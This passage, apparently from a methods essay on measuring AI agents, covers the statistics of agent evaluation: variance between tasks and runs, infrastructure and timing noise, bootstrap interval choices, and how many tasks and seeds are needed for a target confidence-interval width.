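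*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) finds the same cancellation using a statistical model with separate effects for tasks, models and the software around them. The cancellation is exact on the paper's scale, which is based on the odds of success, but only approximate in percentage points. For example, the same odds ratio that raises a success rate from 50% to 60% raises one of 98% to only 98.7%. So even if A is better than B by the same odds ratio on every task, some variance between tasks remains when the difference is measured in percentage points.

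The ICC of a single agent also varies widely. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), four voice agents had ICCs of 0.27 to 0.31 for task completion, based on 213 scenarios with five trials each. In *cua-speedrun*, GPT-6 Astra passed 42 of 50 computer-use tasks in all five runs, two in four runs and six in none, counting only full credit as a pass. This gives an ICC of about 0.93, so repeating the runs of such an agent adds little information.

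Mustahsan and colleagues recommend trusting a gain in accuracy only if the ICC also rises. This seems too strict, because the ICC depends on the spread of task difficulty as well as on the agent's consistency. GPT-4o's ICC was lowest on level 3, but its run variance there was about 0.04, compared with 0.08 on level 1. It nearly always failed the level 3 questions, so its results varied little between runs. The ICC was still low because the questions hardly differed in difficulty for GPT-4o. A single agent's ICC also can't show how strongly its results correlate with another agent's, which largely determines the precision of a comparison.

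Their advice on the number of trials has a related weakness. The estimated ICC fell as they added trials, and they concluded that it takes 8 to 16 trials to settle on the easier levels and about 32 on level 3. They attribute the fall to regression to the mean. But their formula for task variance leaves out the small-K correction, and this alone predicts almost the whole decline. For GPT-4o on level 1, starting from the 64-trial result:

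| Trials per question | Reported ICC | ICC predicted from the missing correction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.648 | 0.638 |
| 4 | 0.614 | 0.602 |
| 8 | 0.587 | 0.581 |
| 16 | 0.574 | 0.570 |
| 32 | 0.567 | 0.564 |

The bias is negligible at 64 trials, so the main results still hold. A planner who corrects for the bias doesn't need 32 trials per task just to avoid it.

### Disturbances that affect many tasks at once

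The formulas so far assume that luck on one task is independent of luck on another. A slow server, a change to the model or a memory limit can affect hundreds of runs at once, and these shared errors don't average out.

Suppose the team runs all of A on one day and all of B on the next, and each day's conditions shift every score by an amount with a standard deviation of 2 points. (These figures are also invented.) The difference between two days then has a standard deviation of 2.8 points. With 369 tasks and one seed, the team expects a half-width of 5 points, but the true half-width is 7.5. Even with unlimited tasks and seeds, it would not fall below 5.5.

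Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, from February 2026, shows how much the computing environment can affect evaluation results. The company ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents, under six resource settings. The strictest setting stopped a task's container, the isolated environment in which the agent works, as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended memory, while the loosest had no limit.

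| Resource limit | Runs lost to infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with the strictest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | No significant change |
| None | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Extra memory, up to three times the recommended amount, mainly prevented crashes, and most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Above that, the success rate rose by almost 4 percentage points while errors fell by only 1.6, because the agent could now use approaches that need a lot of memory. On one statistics task, some models ran out of memory installing a large set of standard packages before they had written any code, while others wrote the mathematics themselves and needed much less. In a similar test on 227 SWE-bench problems with ten runs each, five times the memory raised the score by 1.5 percentage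 points.

Anthropic advises being skeptical of leaderboard gaps under 3 points unless the setups are documented and match. Terminal-Bench's maintainers have since used Anthropic's method to set the resources for version 4.0, which also gives agents eight hours per task. They report that frontier models now rarely or never run out of time.

Running A and B under the same limits prevents the most obvious error, but the limits can still affect which condition scores higher. If planning leads the agent to choose tools that use less memory, the benefit of planning will look larger under a tight memory limit. The team's result would then apply only to that limit.

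The effect of time is harder to control. Anthropic has noticed pass rates changing with the time of day but has not measured the effect formally. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, measured it by giving a fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours for about three months. Daily and weekly rhythms accounted for about 20% of the variance in the ten-answer averages, with a range of 14 points from peak to trough. They suspect that providers save computing power at busy times but have no direct evidence of this. In a shorter check, *Agents of Discovery* (2025) found that an agent using GPT-4.1 responded faster at the weekend but performed about equally well on all five days tested.

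A provider may also change a model without notice. In *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026), some conditions ran at least a day apart on a model with no permanent version number. The paper acknowledges that a change to the model could explain part of the difference between them. Using a dated version, where the provider offers one, reduces this risk.

Training is another source of shared luck. Suppose someone compares two training methods by training one model with each and testing both on thousands of questions. Each model's training seed affects all its answers, so adding questions or repeats can't average out the seed's effect. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) considers a similar case, in which an automated process evolves an agent. It uses the law of total variance to separate the variance from evaluating the finished agent from the variance due to which agent the process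 happened to produce. Estimating the second part requires running the whole process several times. The team avoids this problem because A and B use the same trained model, and its claim is about the planning step with that model.

### Interleaving the two conditions

The usual defence against disturbances over time is to interleave A and B so that both run under the same conditions. *Conducting Repeatable Experiments in Highly Variable Cloud Computing Environments* (Abedi and Brecht, 2017) tested interleaving on hourly speed measurements that other researchers had taken on Amazon's servers for a month. Abedi and Brecht labelled some measurements A and others B, although all came from the same system, so any difference between A and B was false.

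A and B were the same system, yet the 95% confidence intervals for 20 consecutive measurements of A and the next 20 of B sometimes failed to overlap. With independent measurements, this should happen in fewer than 1% of comparisons, but it happened in 4% to 15% of them on 12 of the 14 data sets. In one case, the system appeared to be 37.8% faster than itself. The intervals were too narrow because they reflected only the variation within each batch of 20.

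Alternating A and B solved most of the problem. On one data set, however, the server's speed rose and fell in step with the alternation, so runs with one label kept falling in the slower hours. Choosing the order at random in each round removed this false difference too. *Duet Benchmarking* (2020) instead runs both versions at the same time, so that they face the same interference.

For the team, interleaving means running A and B close together on each task, in random order, and spreading the five seeds over several days. If a slow afternoon lowers both success rates by 3 points, the drop cancels out of the paired difference. The estimate of s² will still be slightly too large, because it uses the separate variances of A's and B's scores, which include such shifts. Interleaving can't cancel a disturbance that affects one condition more than the other. If planning makes runs longer, for instance,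 a slow server will cause more timeouts under A.

The team can also check for shared disturbances by treating its five seeds as five complete passes through the 40 tasks. If runs are independent, the average difference should vary between passes with a variance of about s²/N = 0.20/40, or a standard deviation of 7 points. A much larger spread would suggest that something affected whole passes, though five passes are enough to reveal only a large disturbance. *PhysDesignBench* (2026) reports a version of the ICC that deliberately ignores shifts common to a whole run. This suits its purpose of checking whether tasks keep their relative scores from run to run, but it would hide the disturbances the team is looking for.

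## The bootstrap interval and what to resample

Every interval so far has come from a formula, the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Many evaluators instead use the bootstrap, a simulation method that Bradley Efron introduced in 1979. Ideally, an evaluator would measure how much an estimate varies by repeating the whole study many times with new tasks. That is too expensive, so the bootstrap treats the study's tasks as a stand-in for the population they came from and draws simulated studies from them.

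For a paired evaluation, the procedure has six steps:

1. On each task, average A's K scores and B's K scores.
2. Subtract B's average from A's to get N paired differences.
3. Draw N tasks at random from the N tasks, with replacement, so that some tasks appear more than once and others not at all. Each drawn task brings its paired difference with it.
4. Average the N drawn differences and record the result.
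5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 several thousand times.
6. Sort the recorded averages and read off the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles. These are the ends of the 95% interval, which statisticians call the percentile interval.

Steps 1 and 2 can determine whether a difference is significant. Wang trained two models from the same starting point and bootstrapped their comparison on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The difference was indistinguishable from noise without pairing and 1.7 standard errors from zero with it, just short of significance. Averaging each model's results over five successive training checkpoints, which served as repeats, raised this to 3.5 standard errors. The variances from the previous section, where task variance was about 1/36 of run variance for this pair, predict almost the same gain, from 1.7 to 3.6.

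### Ten tasks by hand

Suppose the team has only ten tasks, with five seeds per condition, and gets these invented paired differences in percentage points:

| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 60 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −20 | −20 | −20 |

On task 1, for instance, A passes four of its five runs and B passes one. The average difference is 10 points.

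One resample might contain tasks 3, 7, 1, 3, 10, 5, 8, 2, 2 and 9. Tasks 2 and 3 each appear twice, and tasks 4 and 6 are missing. The drawn differences add up to 160, so their average is 16 points. Another resample might contain tasks 9, 4, 6, 10, 1, 8, 8, 5, 7 and 3, whose differences average 4 points.

A computer would normally repeat this a few thousand times, but with ten tasks it can also count all ten billion ordered draws exactly. Of these, 1.8% average −8 points or lower and 3.5% average −6 or lower, so the 2.5th percentile is −6. Similarly, 97.3% average 26 or lower and 98.4% average 28 or lower, so the 97.5th percentile is 28. The interval therefore runs from −6 to 28 points. Because it includes zero, ten tasks are too few to tell whether planning helps.

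The team's real pilot has 40 tasks, and its paired differences have a variance of 0.08. The same procedure gives an interval of about 10 ± 9 points.

### Matching the resampling to the claim

The bootstrap varies only what it resamples, so the evaluator should resample whatever would change if someone repeated the study in the way the claim implies.

If the claim is about tasks like the ones tested, a repeat of the evaluation would use new tasks, so the evaluator resamples tasks. The evaluator doesn't need to resample the runs separately, because each paired difference already includes the random variation from its runs.

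Repeats of one task are not independent, so resampling single runs would be a mistake. Resampling the pilot's 200 single-run differences would give a half-width of 6.8 points, compared with 8.7 for resampling tasks.

If the claim is only about the tasks tested, a repeat of the evaluation would use the same tasks and new runs. The evaluator then keeps every task and resamples the seeds within it, separately for A and B. For the team's pilot, this gives an interval with a half-width of about 6 points.

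Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, used this second method. They tested agents on MLE-bench, a benchmark of past machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle, where one attempt can take 24 hours. One of their agents, Malena, works in a single long session. They compared it with four strategies in which an outer program organizes a series of shorter sessions. The measure was the share of runs good enough for a medal, and each interval held the 29 tasks fixed and resampled only the seeds:

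| Malena compared with | Gain in medal rate | 95% interval | Tasks won / lost / tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N (independent attempts) | 11.9 points | 5.6 to 18.6 | 11 / 2 / 16 |
| Chain (always improves the latest solution) | 7.7 points | 1.1 to 14.8 | 9 / 3 / 17 |
| Greedy (always improves the best solution) | 6.6 points | 0.5 to 12.8 | 8 / 4 / 17 |
| UCB1 (also tries neglected solutions) | 6.6 points | 0.4 to 12.9 | 7 / 3 / 19 |

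All four gains are significant for these 29 competitions, but the evidence that they extend to other competitions is weaker. If Malena and UCB1 were equally good, a split of wins at least as uneven as 7 to 3 would occur 34% of the time. The corresponding figures are 39% for Greedy, 15% for Chain and 2% for Best-of-N. This check is rough because it ignores the size of each win, but it suggests that only the advantage over Best-of-N clearly extends beyond the tasks tested. The paper's practical conclusion is about current machine-learning benchmarks in general, which is closer to a claim about other competitions than to one about these 29.

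Resampling seeds also makes the interval too narrow when there are few seeds. Drawing K scores with replacement from the same K scores reproduces only (K − 1)/K of the run variance, so the interval is 29% too narrow with two seeds, 18% with three and 11% with five. With one seed it has no width. Adding tasks doesn't help, because the shortfall is the same on every task. The evaluator can correct the interval by multiplying its half-width by √(K/(K − 1)), or avoid the problem by calculating the standard error directly as √(s²/(NK)).

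The statistical protocol that Brilliantov and colleagues describe does not include this correction. They note that published results on MLE-bench rarely use more than three seeds. With three seeds per task, the correction would widen the interval for UCB1 from about ±6.3 to ±7.7 points, and the interval would then include zero.

### When all tasks share a seed

When a study compares ways of training a model, each training seed affects the results on every task, so a repeat of the study would use new tasks and newly trained models.

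May, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Evaluating Agents Across Runtime Contracts*. Their agents solve tasks by writing Python code in several steps. Some software environments keep the agent's variables between steps, while others erase them. The researchers trained agents in one kind of environment, tested them in both, and scored each solution as a fraction of the best possible one. They wanted to know whether a mismatch does more harm when the agent may make only 25 tool calls per step instead of 80.

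Each agent was trained with three seeds, and every version was run on the same eight tasks. The results form a table with a row for each training seed and a column for each task. A *crossed* bootstrap draws three rows with replacement and, separately, eight columns with replacement, then averages the cells where they meet. The harm from a mismatch grew by 0.45 under the tighter limit, and 5,000 resamples gave an interval from 0.13 to 0.71.

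May and colleagues say they do not rely on this interval, because three seeds and eight tasks are too few. One resample in nine contains only one training seed, and resampling three seeds reproduces only two thirds of the variance between them. May and colleagues give more weight to the effect being positive for all three seeds. That is also weak evidence, since it would happen one time in eight if each sign were decided by a coin toss. The sizes of the three effects are more informative. They were 0.37, 0.47 and 0.51, so retraining changed the result little, at least on those eight tasks.

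Their larger test used 25 tasks but only one training seed. It gave an effect of 0.31, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.57. Here they resampled only tasks, so the interval accounts for the choice of tasks but not for variation between training runs.

The team doesn't need a crossed bootstrap, because both conditions use the same trained model and the random variation in each run is independent. Crossing would treat the first seed on task 1 and the first seed on task 2 as related when they are not. It would count the random variation in individual runs more than twice and make the pilot's interval about a third too wide. This would change if the team ran each seed as a complete pass through the tasks and a slow server affected whole passes, because each pass would then be a seed shared across tasks.

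### Counting run luck twice

Resampling tasks and then resampling the seeds within each drawn task counts run variance twice. This approach is common, and it looks thorough because both tasks and runs are random.

The variance of the paired differences across tasks, ω² + s²/K, already includes the run luck that averaging has not removed. Resampling the seeds within each drawn task adds more. K draws from K scores reproduce (K − 1)/K of the run variance, and averaging divides the result by K:

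extra variance from resampling seeds = (s²/K) × (K − 1)/K

In the team's example, ω² is 0.04 and s² is 0.20. With three seeds, the correct variance is 0.04 + 0.20/3 = 0.107. The second stage adds 0.044, for a total of 0.151. Since √(0.151/0.107) is about 1.19, the interval is about 19% too wide.

| Seeds per task and condition | Correct variance | Variance after resampling both | Interval too wide by |
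|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.140 | 0.190 | 16% |
| 3 | 0.107 | 0.151 | 19% |
| 5 | 0.080 | 0.112 | 18% |
| 10 | 0.060 | 0.078 | 14% |

With one seed there is no error, because the second stage can only redraw the same run. With very many seeds the error nearly disappears, because averaging leaves almost no run-to-run variation to count twice. Most studies fall between these extremes. The error is larger when the two conditions are very similar and task variance is small. For the pair of models that Wang trained from the same starting point, five seeds would give an interval about 30% too wide.

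To make up for an interval that is 19% too wide, the team would need 42% more tasks.

### When there are few tasks

With few tasks, the percentile interval is too narrow. The usual comparison is the *t* interval, which replaces 1.96 with a larger number because a standard deviation estimated from a few tasks is uncertain. The multiplier is 2.26 for 10 tasks, 2.09 for 20, and 2.02 for 40.

The percentile interval doesn't account for this uncertainty. It also slightly underestimates the variance, because the spread among resamples reflects a variance computed by dividing by N instead of the N − 1 that gives an unbiased estimate. For 10 tasks, the two effects together make the percentile interval 18% narrower than the *t* interval, since √(9/10) × 1.96/2.26 = 0.82.

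The table also shows coverage, the share of such intervals that contain the true effect. The figures are based on the assumption that the paired differences have a roughly normal distribution.

| Tasks | Percentile interval compared with *t* interval | Coverage of a "95%" percentile interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% narrower | about 90% |
| 20 | 9% narrower | about 93% |
| 40 | 4% narrower | about 94% |
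| 369 | 0.5% narrower | about 95% |

In the ten-task case, the *t* interval runs from −10.5 to 30.5 points, while the percentile interval ran from −6 to 28.

The bootstrap fails completely when all the paired differences are equal, because every resample then has the same average and the interval has no width. If the team ran ten tasks with one seed each, the two conditions would tie on all ten about 6% of the time. The bootstrap interval would then run from zero to zero, even though the true effect is 10 points. Ten ties are compatible with the conditions disagreeing on as many as a quarter of all tasks.

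This happens with real data too. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, calculated intervals for many models on 15 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. For some models, the bootstrap interval and the interval from the usual formula both had zero width.

"Few" here refers to the number of units the evaluator resamples. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, studied single-model scores on benchmarks with grouped problems, and resampled whole groups. The 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with 100 mathematics problems from 10 templates, 53% of the time with 40 coding tasks from two software repositories, and never with 40 tasks from one repository. This will matter for a study whose tasks come from only a few families.

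### Other bootstrap intervals, and how many resamples to draw

Two refinements of the percentile interval are common, and they fix different problems.

The BCa ("bias-corrected and accelerated") interval, also due to Efron, adjusts for skewed data. It uses the same resamples but takes its ends from different percentiles, which depend on how many resample averages fall below the observed average and how skewed the paired differences are. In the ten-task case, a few large gains make the data slightly skewed, and the BCa interval runs from the 3.4th to the 98.3rd percentile. The ends stay at −6 and 28, because the resample averages come in steps of 2 points and the adjustment is too small to reach the next step. BCa does little about the narrowness of small-sample intervals, since it relies on the same resample averages.

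The studentized interval, or bootstrap-*t*, does address the narrowness. For each resample, the computer also calculates a standard error and divides the difference between the resample's average and the original average by it. Percentiles of these ratios replace the 1.96 in the usual formula. The method therefore estimates from the data the larger multiplier that the *t* interval takes from theory, and the multiplier can differ between the two ends.

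The bootstrap-t interval becomes unstable when many differences are tied. If the two conditions disagree on only one of ten tasks, about 35% of resamples will omit that task. The standard error in those resamples is zero, so the t-statistic, which divides by it, is undefined.

For a plain average of paired differences, the *t* interval is the simplest choice when tasks are few, and the studentized interval is a reasonable alternative when the differences are clearly skewed. With several hundred tasks, all these intervals are nearly the same.

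Bootstrap results vary because of both the original sample and the random resampling (Hesterberg, 2014, *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*). Drawing more resamples reduces only the variation from resampling, so it can't make up for having only ten tasks. If the half-width is 5 points, then with 1,000 resamples each end of the percentile interval will typically be about 0.2 points away from where unlimited resamples would put it. With 10,000 resamples, the error is about 0.07 points. Resampling takes seconds and agent runs can take hours, so there is little reason to use fewer than 10,000.

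### Is the bootstrap necessary?

Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for most evaluations. The central limit theorem says that the average of many independent scores is approximately normally distributed, whatever the distribution of the individual scores, so the standard error is enough to build an interval. Miller makes an exception for complicated sampling schemes or estimators. The crossed design that May and colleagues used would be an example of such a scheme, and a median or a ratio of two costs would be examples of such estimators.

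The algebra supports Miller on simple averages. Wang shows that for pass-or-fail scores, resampling tasks gives the same variance as calculating it directly from the paired differences. In the team's example with one seed, both methods give 0.24.

Bowyer and colleagues object to the normal approximation itself. They simulated 80,000 small evaluations with known success rates, using 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the standard 95% interval for one model's score contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap interval also fell short of 95%, so their results don't support using it in place of the formula.

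They recommend two alternatives. The Wilson interval uses an adjusted formula, so its width doesn't shrink to zero when a model gets every question right, but it applies only to a single success rate. For comparisons they prefer Bayesian intervals. A Bayesian analysis starts with a *prior*, a description of which values are plausible before seeing the data, and updates it with the results. They use a prior in which every success rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely for each model and the two models' results are positively correlated.

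Bowyer and colleagues tested this method on simulated paired data with one pass-or-fail result per model and question. With few questions, all the non-Bayesian methods gave intervals that were too narrow, while the paired Bayesian intervals had close to the right coverage. This test favours the Bayesian method, though, because the simulation drew its success rates and correlations from the same prior that the analysis assumed, which gives Bayesian intervals the right coverage by construction. They also tried success rates that didn't match the prior. Bayesian coverage was generally still at least as good as the normal approximation's, and often better when samples were small.

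The two sides disagree less than the paper's title suggests. Miller's argument assumes a large number of questions, and Bowyer and colleagues accept that the approximation works for thousands, though they deliberately avoid naming an exact number at which it becomes reliable. In practice, the two sides disagree about evaluations with tens to hundreds of tasks, which is the usual size for agents.

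Several of their objections don't apply to an average paired difference. One is that the usual interval can extend below 0% or above 100% when a model fails or passes nearly everything. A paired difference can range from −100 to 100 points, and for two similar agents the average is usually near the middle of that range. Another objection is about scores that are not simple averages, but an average paired difference is a simple average.

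They also reject the *t* interval. In their simulations of unpaired comparisons, it had better coverage than the normal interval, but with very few questions it was wider than 1. They call such an interval useless because the interval from 0 to 1 always contains the true value. That is true of a single success rate, but a difference between two rates can lie anywhere from −1 to 1. In the ten-task case above, the *t* interval is 0.41 wide, which is imprecise but still informative.

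The objection about intervals that shrink towards zero does apply. With one seed per task, the precision of a paired comparison depends on the tasks that only one condition passes. In the team's example, these make up 25% of tasks, so 369 tasks would include about 92 of them, which is plenty for a normal approximation. But two versions of a strong agent might disagree on only 2% of tasks. Then 300 tasks would include about six disagreements, and the normal, *t* and bootstrap intervals would all be unreliable. The number of disagreements is therefore a better guide to whether these intervals are reliable than the number of tasks. When there are few disagreements, the evaluator can use an exact test on those tasks alone, or the paired Bayesian method.

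Repeated runs make the problem less severe. With five seeds per condition, a paired difference can take 11 values, from −100 to 100 points in steps of 20, so exact ties are less common and the distribution of the average is closer to normal. Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian method would have to be extended to handle such data, because it models a single pass or fail for each model on each question. For its pilot of 40 tasks and five seeds, the team can use the *t* interval, which has a half-width of 9.0 points, compared with 8.7 for the percentile interval.

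## From a target half-width to a number of tasks

The pilot's two variances, 0.04 between tasks and 0.20 between runs, determine how many tasks the team's main study needs. The paired difference on each task has a variance of ω² + s²/K, and averaging over N tasks divides this by N. The half-width is 1.96 standard errors, or:

h = 1.96 √((ω² + s²/K) / N)

Squaring both sides and solving for N gives the number of tasks:

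N = 1.96² (ω² + s²/K) / h²

The factor 1.96² is for a 95% confidence interval. A 90% interval would use 1.645² and need about 30% fewer tasks. Extra seeds shrink only the second term in the bracket. If the claim is only about the tasks tested, ω² drops out of the formula. The half-width is a fraction, so 5 percentage points is 0.05.

With five seeds, the variance is 0.04 + 0.20/5 = 0.08, and N is 3.84 × 0.08 / 0.0025, which rounds up to 123.

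| Seeds per task and condition | Variance of a paired difference | Tasks for a half-width of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.240 | 369 |
| 3 | 0.107 | 164 |
| 5 | 0.080 | 123 |
| 10 | 0.060 | 93 |
| Unlimited | 0.040 | 62 |

Adding seeds reduces the number of tasks needed, but never below 62. It also raises the total number of runs, from 738 with one seed to 1,230 with five, so the cheapest choice depends on what each task and each run costs.

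Because h is squared, halving it quadruples N. With five seeds, a half-width of 2.5 points requires 492 tasks, and one of 10 points requires 31.

N is the number of tasks, and a planner who counts pairs of runs instead will expect too much precision. The formula gives 369 tasks with one seed each. Running 74 tasks with five seeds each also makes about 370 pairs, but the half-width would be 6.4 points. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) reports a pilot of 42 pairs, which implied that the main study needed 55 pairs per model for one outcome and 92 for another. The main study repeated each of 36 tasks 13 times. Repeats of the same task gave such similar results that the variance was 2.4 to 12.4 times what independent pairs would have given, depending on the model and outcome. The planned power therefore no longer applied, and for one model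 the observed effect of 27.6 points was below the smallest effect the design could reliably detect, 34.9 points.

### Planning without guessing the effect

The formula doesn't include the size of the effect. Maxwell, Kelley and Rausch (2008) count this as a major advantage in *Sample Size Planning for Statistical Power and Accuracy in Parameter Estimation*, because it is usually what a planner knows least about. They call choosing a sample size that makes the confidence interval narrow enough "accuracy in parameter estimation".

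For pass-or-fail scores, the size of the effect slightly changes the number of tasks needed, because with one seed the variance in the team's example is 0.25 minus the square of the effect. If planning made no difference but the conditions still disagreed on 25% of tasks, the team would need 385 tasks instead of 369.

### Precision and power

Power planning starts from an effect δ that the study should be able to detect. To be significant, the estimate must lie at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For this to happen 80% of the time, the true effect must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond that line. Miller turns this into a sample-size formula:

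N = (1.96 + 0.84)² (ω² + σ²_A/K_A + σ²_B/K_B) / δ²

Here σ²_A and σ²_B are the run variances of the two conditions, which may have different numbers of seeds. If both have K seeds, the bracketed term is ω² + s²/K. The two formulas then differ only in the multiplier and in whether h or δ is in the denominator.

A study with 80% power for an effect δ therefore has a standard error of δ/2.80. A study with a half-width of 5 points has 80% power for an effect of 5 × 2.80/1.96, or about 7.1 points, and 90% power for an effect of 8.3 points. If the true effect is only 5 points, the same as the half-width, the study has an even chance of finding it significant.

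Maxwell and colleagues use the rule in the other direction, estimating the half-width as about 0.7 times the effect that a study can detect with 80% power. They imagine a researcher who recruits 64 people per group, enough to detect a standardized effect of 0.50, and then observes exactly 0.50. The result is significant, but the interval runs from 0.15 to 0.85, so the effect could be smaller than "small" or larger than "large". Similarly, if the team planned for 80% power to detect 10 points, it would need only 63 tasks with five seeds, but an estimate of 10 points would have an interval from 3 to 17.

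In a worked example, Miller calculates that detecting a difference of 3 points with 80% power takes 969 questions, and suggests that new evaluations have at least 1,000. The calculation uses a variance of 1/9 that should have been 1/12, which would reduce the number to 727. It also assumes no run variance. With one seed per task, the team would need about 2,100 tasks to detect 3 points, so 1,000 is a poor default for agents.

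### When each aim fits

Power suits a question about the direction of an effect, and precision suits one about its size. Maxwell and colleagues illustrate the first with a classic psychology experiment in which people rated a boring study after receiving either $1 or $20. Competing theories predicted opposite results, so the question was which group would rate the study higher. The $1 group did. With a graduate admissions test, the question is how strongly scores are related to later success, since hardly anyone doubts that the two rise together. A correlation of 0.40 among 100 students has an interval from 0.22 to 0.55, which leaves the strength of the relation quite uncertain.

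Lakens, in *Sample Size Justification*, draws the same line between estimating a quantity and testing whether the data can reject certain effect sizes. Bland (2009), in *The tyranny of power*, goes further and would base the sample size of most clinical trials on the width of the confidence interval instead of on power. Bland considers it inconsistent that journals insist on confidence intervals in the results while researchers choose sample sizes by significance tests. For a trial comparing two treatments for narrowed neck arteries, Bland expected little difference between them and chose the sample size by interval width. With 1,500 patients, the interval for the difference in serious events within 30 days would have a half-width of 3.0 percentage points. The protocol still reported that the trial could detect a difference of 4.7 points with 80% power. Bland accepts that a test is the better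 aim when the main question is whether there is any evidence at all.

Precision matters most when the goal is to show no difference, for instance that a cheaper agent is about as good as an expensive one. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) sets out a study with 288 pairs of runs from matched starting states, drawn from 144 tasks and repeated three times. The expected standard error is 3.0 to 3.5 points, small enough to detect effects of about 8 to 10 points. But the margins for calling two conditions equivalent are 5 points, and a 95% interval with a half-width of 6 to 7 points can't fit inside them, even if the estimate is exactly zero. According to the paper, the study can establish the sign of its main effects, but it can't establish equivalence unless pairing helps more than assumed. That would take the equivalent of about 1,500 independent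 pairs, and the study is expected to provide 400 to 550.

The team should aim for precision. Writing a plan first uses extra tokens and time on every task, so the team needs to know how much it helps. If A and B were two prompts that cost the same to run, the team could adopt the better one, and power would be the more natural aim.

### Choosing the half-width from the decision

A half-width of 5 points is one choice among many. Higgs and Amrhein (2025), in *Giving less power to statistical power*, suggest first deciding which effects would matter in practice, which would not, and which fall in a grey zone between. In their example, a blood-pressure drug is clinically relevant if it lowers pressure by at least 10 units and not relevant below 6, so the grey zone is 4 units wide. An interval no wider than that can't contain both relevant and irrelevant effects, so the half-width should be at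 most 2 units.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the team decides a gain of 12 points would clearly justify the cost of planning and a gain of 2 points clearly would not. The grey zone is then 10 points wide, which gives a half-width of 5. An interval from 5 to 15 would rule out a gain as small as 2 points but leave open whether the gain reaches 12. Higgs and Amrhein accept that an interval may land in the grey zone however well the study is designed. They also warn against setting the zone from earlier estimates, such as a pilot's. The pilot's 10-point gain is evidence about planning's effect, but the team still has to judge how large a gain would justify its cost.

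Some decisions depend on a single threshold. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluator who advances a model only if its success rate exceeds a threshold. An interval entirely above the threshold supports advancing the model, and one that crosses it is inconclusive. For comparing agents, *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (Huang, 2026) recommends setting the threshold at the smallest improvement that would justify preferring one agent, given the costs and risks.

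If the team's cut-off were 5 points and the true effect 10, an interval with a half-width of 5 would lie entirely above the cut-off only when the estimate exceeded 10, which happens half the time. To raise that chance to 80%, the team can use the distance between the true effect and the cut-off as δ in Miller's formula. With five seeds, this gives 252 tasks and a half-width of 3.5 points. But the team then has to guess the true effect.

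Planners sometimes run a fixed share of an existing benchmark instead, which is risky because the share needed varies widely between benchmarks. Huang replayed public results as if the evaluator had stopped early, to find what share of tasks would give the same verdict as the full benchmark on which of two agents scored higher. A share counted as enough if wrong verdicts in either direction stayed within 5%, the tasks covered every required group, and no more than a quarter of comparisons remained unresolved. AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in everyday apps, needed 15% of its tasks, while SWE-bench Verified needed 90%. On the smaller SWE-bench Lite, even 95% was not enough. These figures apply to matching a verdict on a fixed set of tasks, and a claim about new tasks would need more evidence.

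*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) reports typical bootstrap intervals of ±1 to ±14 points for single agents' scores, depending on the benchmark. At ±14 points, an evaluator can tell a weak agent from a strong one but can't measure an improvement like the team's.

### The chance of meeting the target

With 123 tasks and five seeds, the team will get a half-width of 5 points or less only about half the time, even if the pilot's variances are exactly right. The formula uses the true variance, but the final interval uses the variance of the tasks the team draws. That sample variance is about as likely to be too high as too low, and when it is too high, the interval is wider than planned.

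Novikov (2018), in *Calculation of sample size guaranteeing the required width*, simulated how often studies with normally distributed data met a target half-width. For a target of a quarter of a standard deviation, the usual formula gave 62 observations, and about 45% of the simulated studies met the target. The share was below half partly because Novikov used the *t* interval, which is slightly wider than the formula assumes. The chance of meeting the target rose to 80% with 73 observations and 90% with 78.

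Maxwell and colleagues use "tolerance" for the accepted risk that the interval will be too wide, so an 80% chance of success corresponds to a tolerance of 0.20. Other statisticians call the chance of success the *assurance*. Planning software may leave assurance out unless the user asks for it. For example, it is optional in *StatClaim* (2026), a system for writing study designs as programs. Without it, the system evaluates precision only at the expected results.

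For roughly normal differences, the sample variance typically misses the true variance by a fraction √(2/N). An approximate plan for an 80% chance is therefore

N₈₀ ≈ N (1 + 0.84 √(2/N)) + 2

where N comes from the original formula and the 2 allows for the *t* interval. For a 90% chance, 1.28 replaces 0.84. An exact calculation gives nearly the same numbers:

| Seeds per task and condition | Tasks from the original formula | Tasks for an 80% chance | Tasks for a 90% chance |
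|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 369 | 394 | 405 |
| 3 | 164 | 181 | 189 |
| 5 | 123 | 138 | 145 |
| 10 | 93 | 106 | 111 |

With one seed, a paired difference can only be −1, 0 or 1, so its distribution is far from normal. This makes the sample variance a little less stable, and the team would need about 398 tasks for an 80% chance of meeting the target half-width and 411 for a 90% chance.

If a single agent's success rate is exactly 50%, the variance is already at its maximum of 0.25, so the interval cannot come out wider than planned. In Novikov's simulations of this case, every study met the target. The interval for a paired difference can miss the target because the two conditions may disagree on more tasks than expected.

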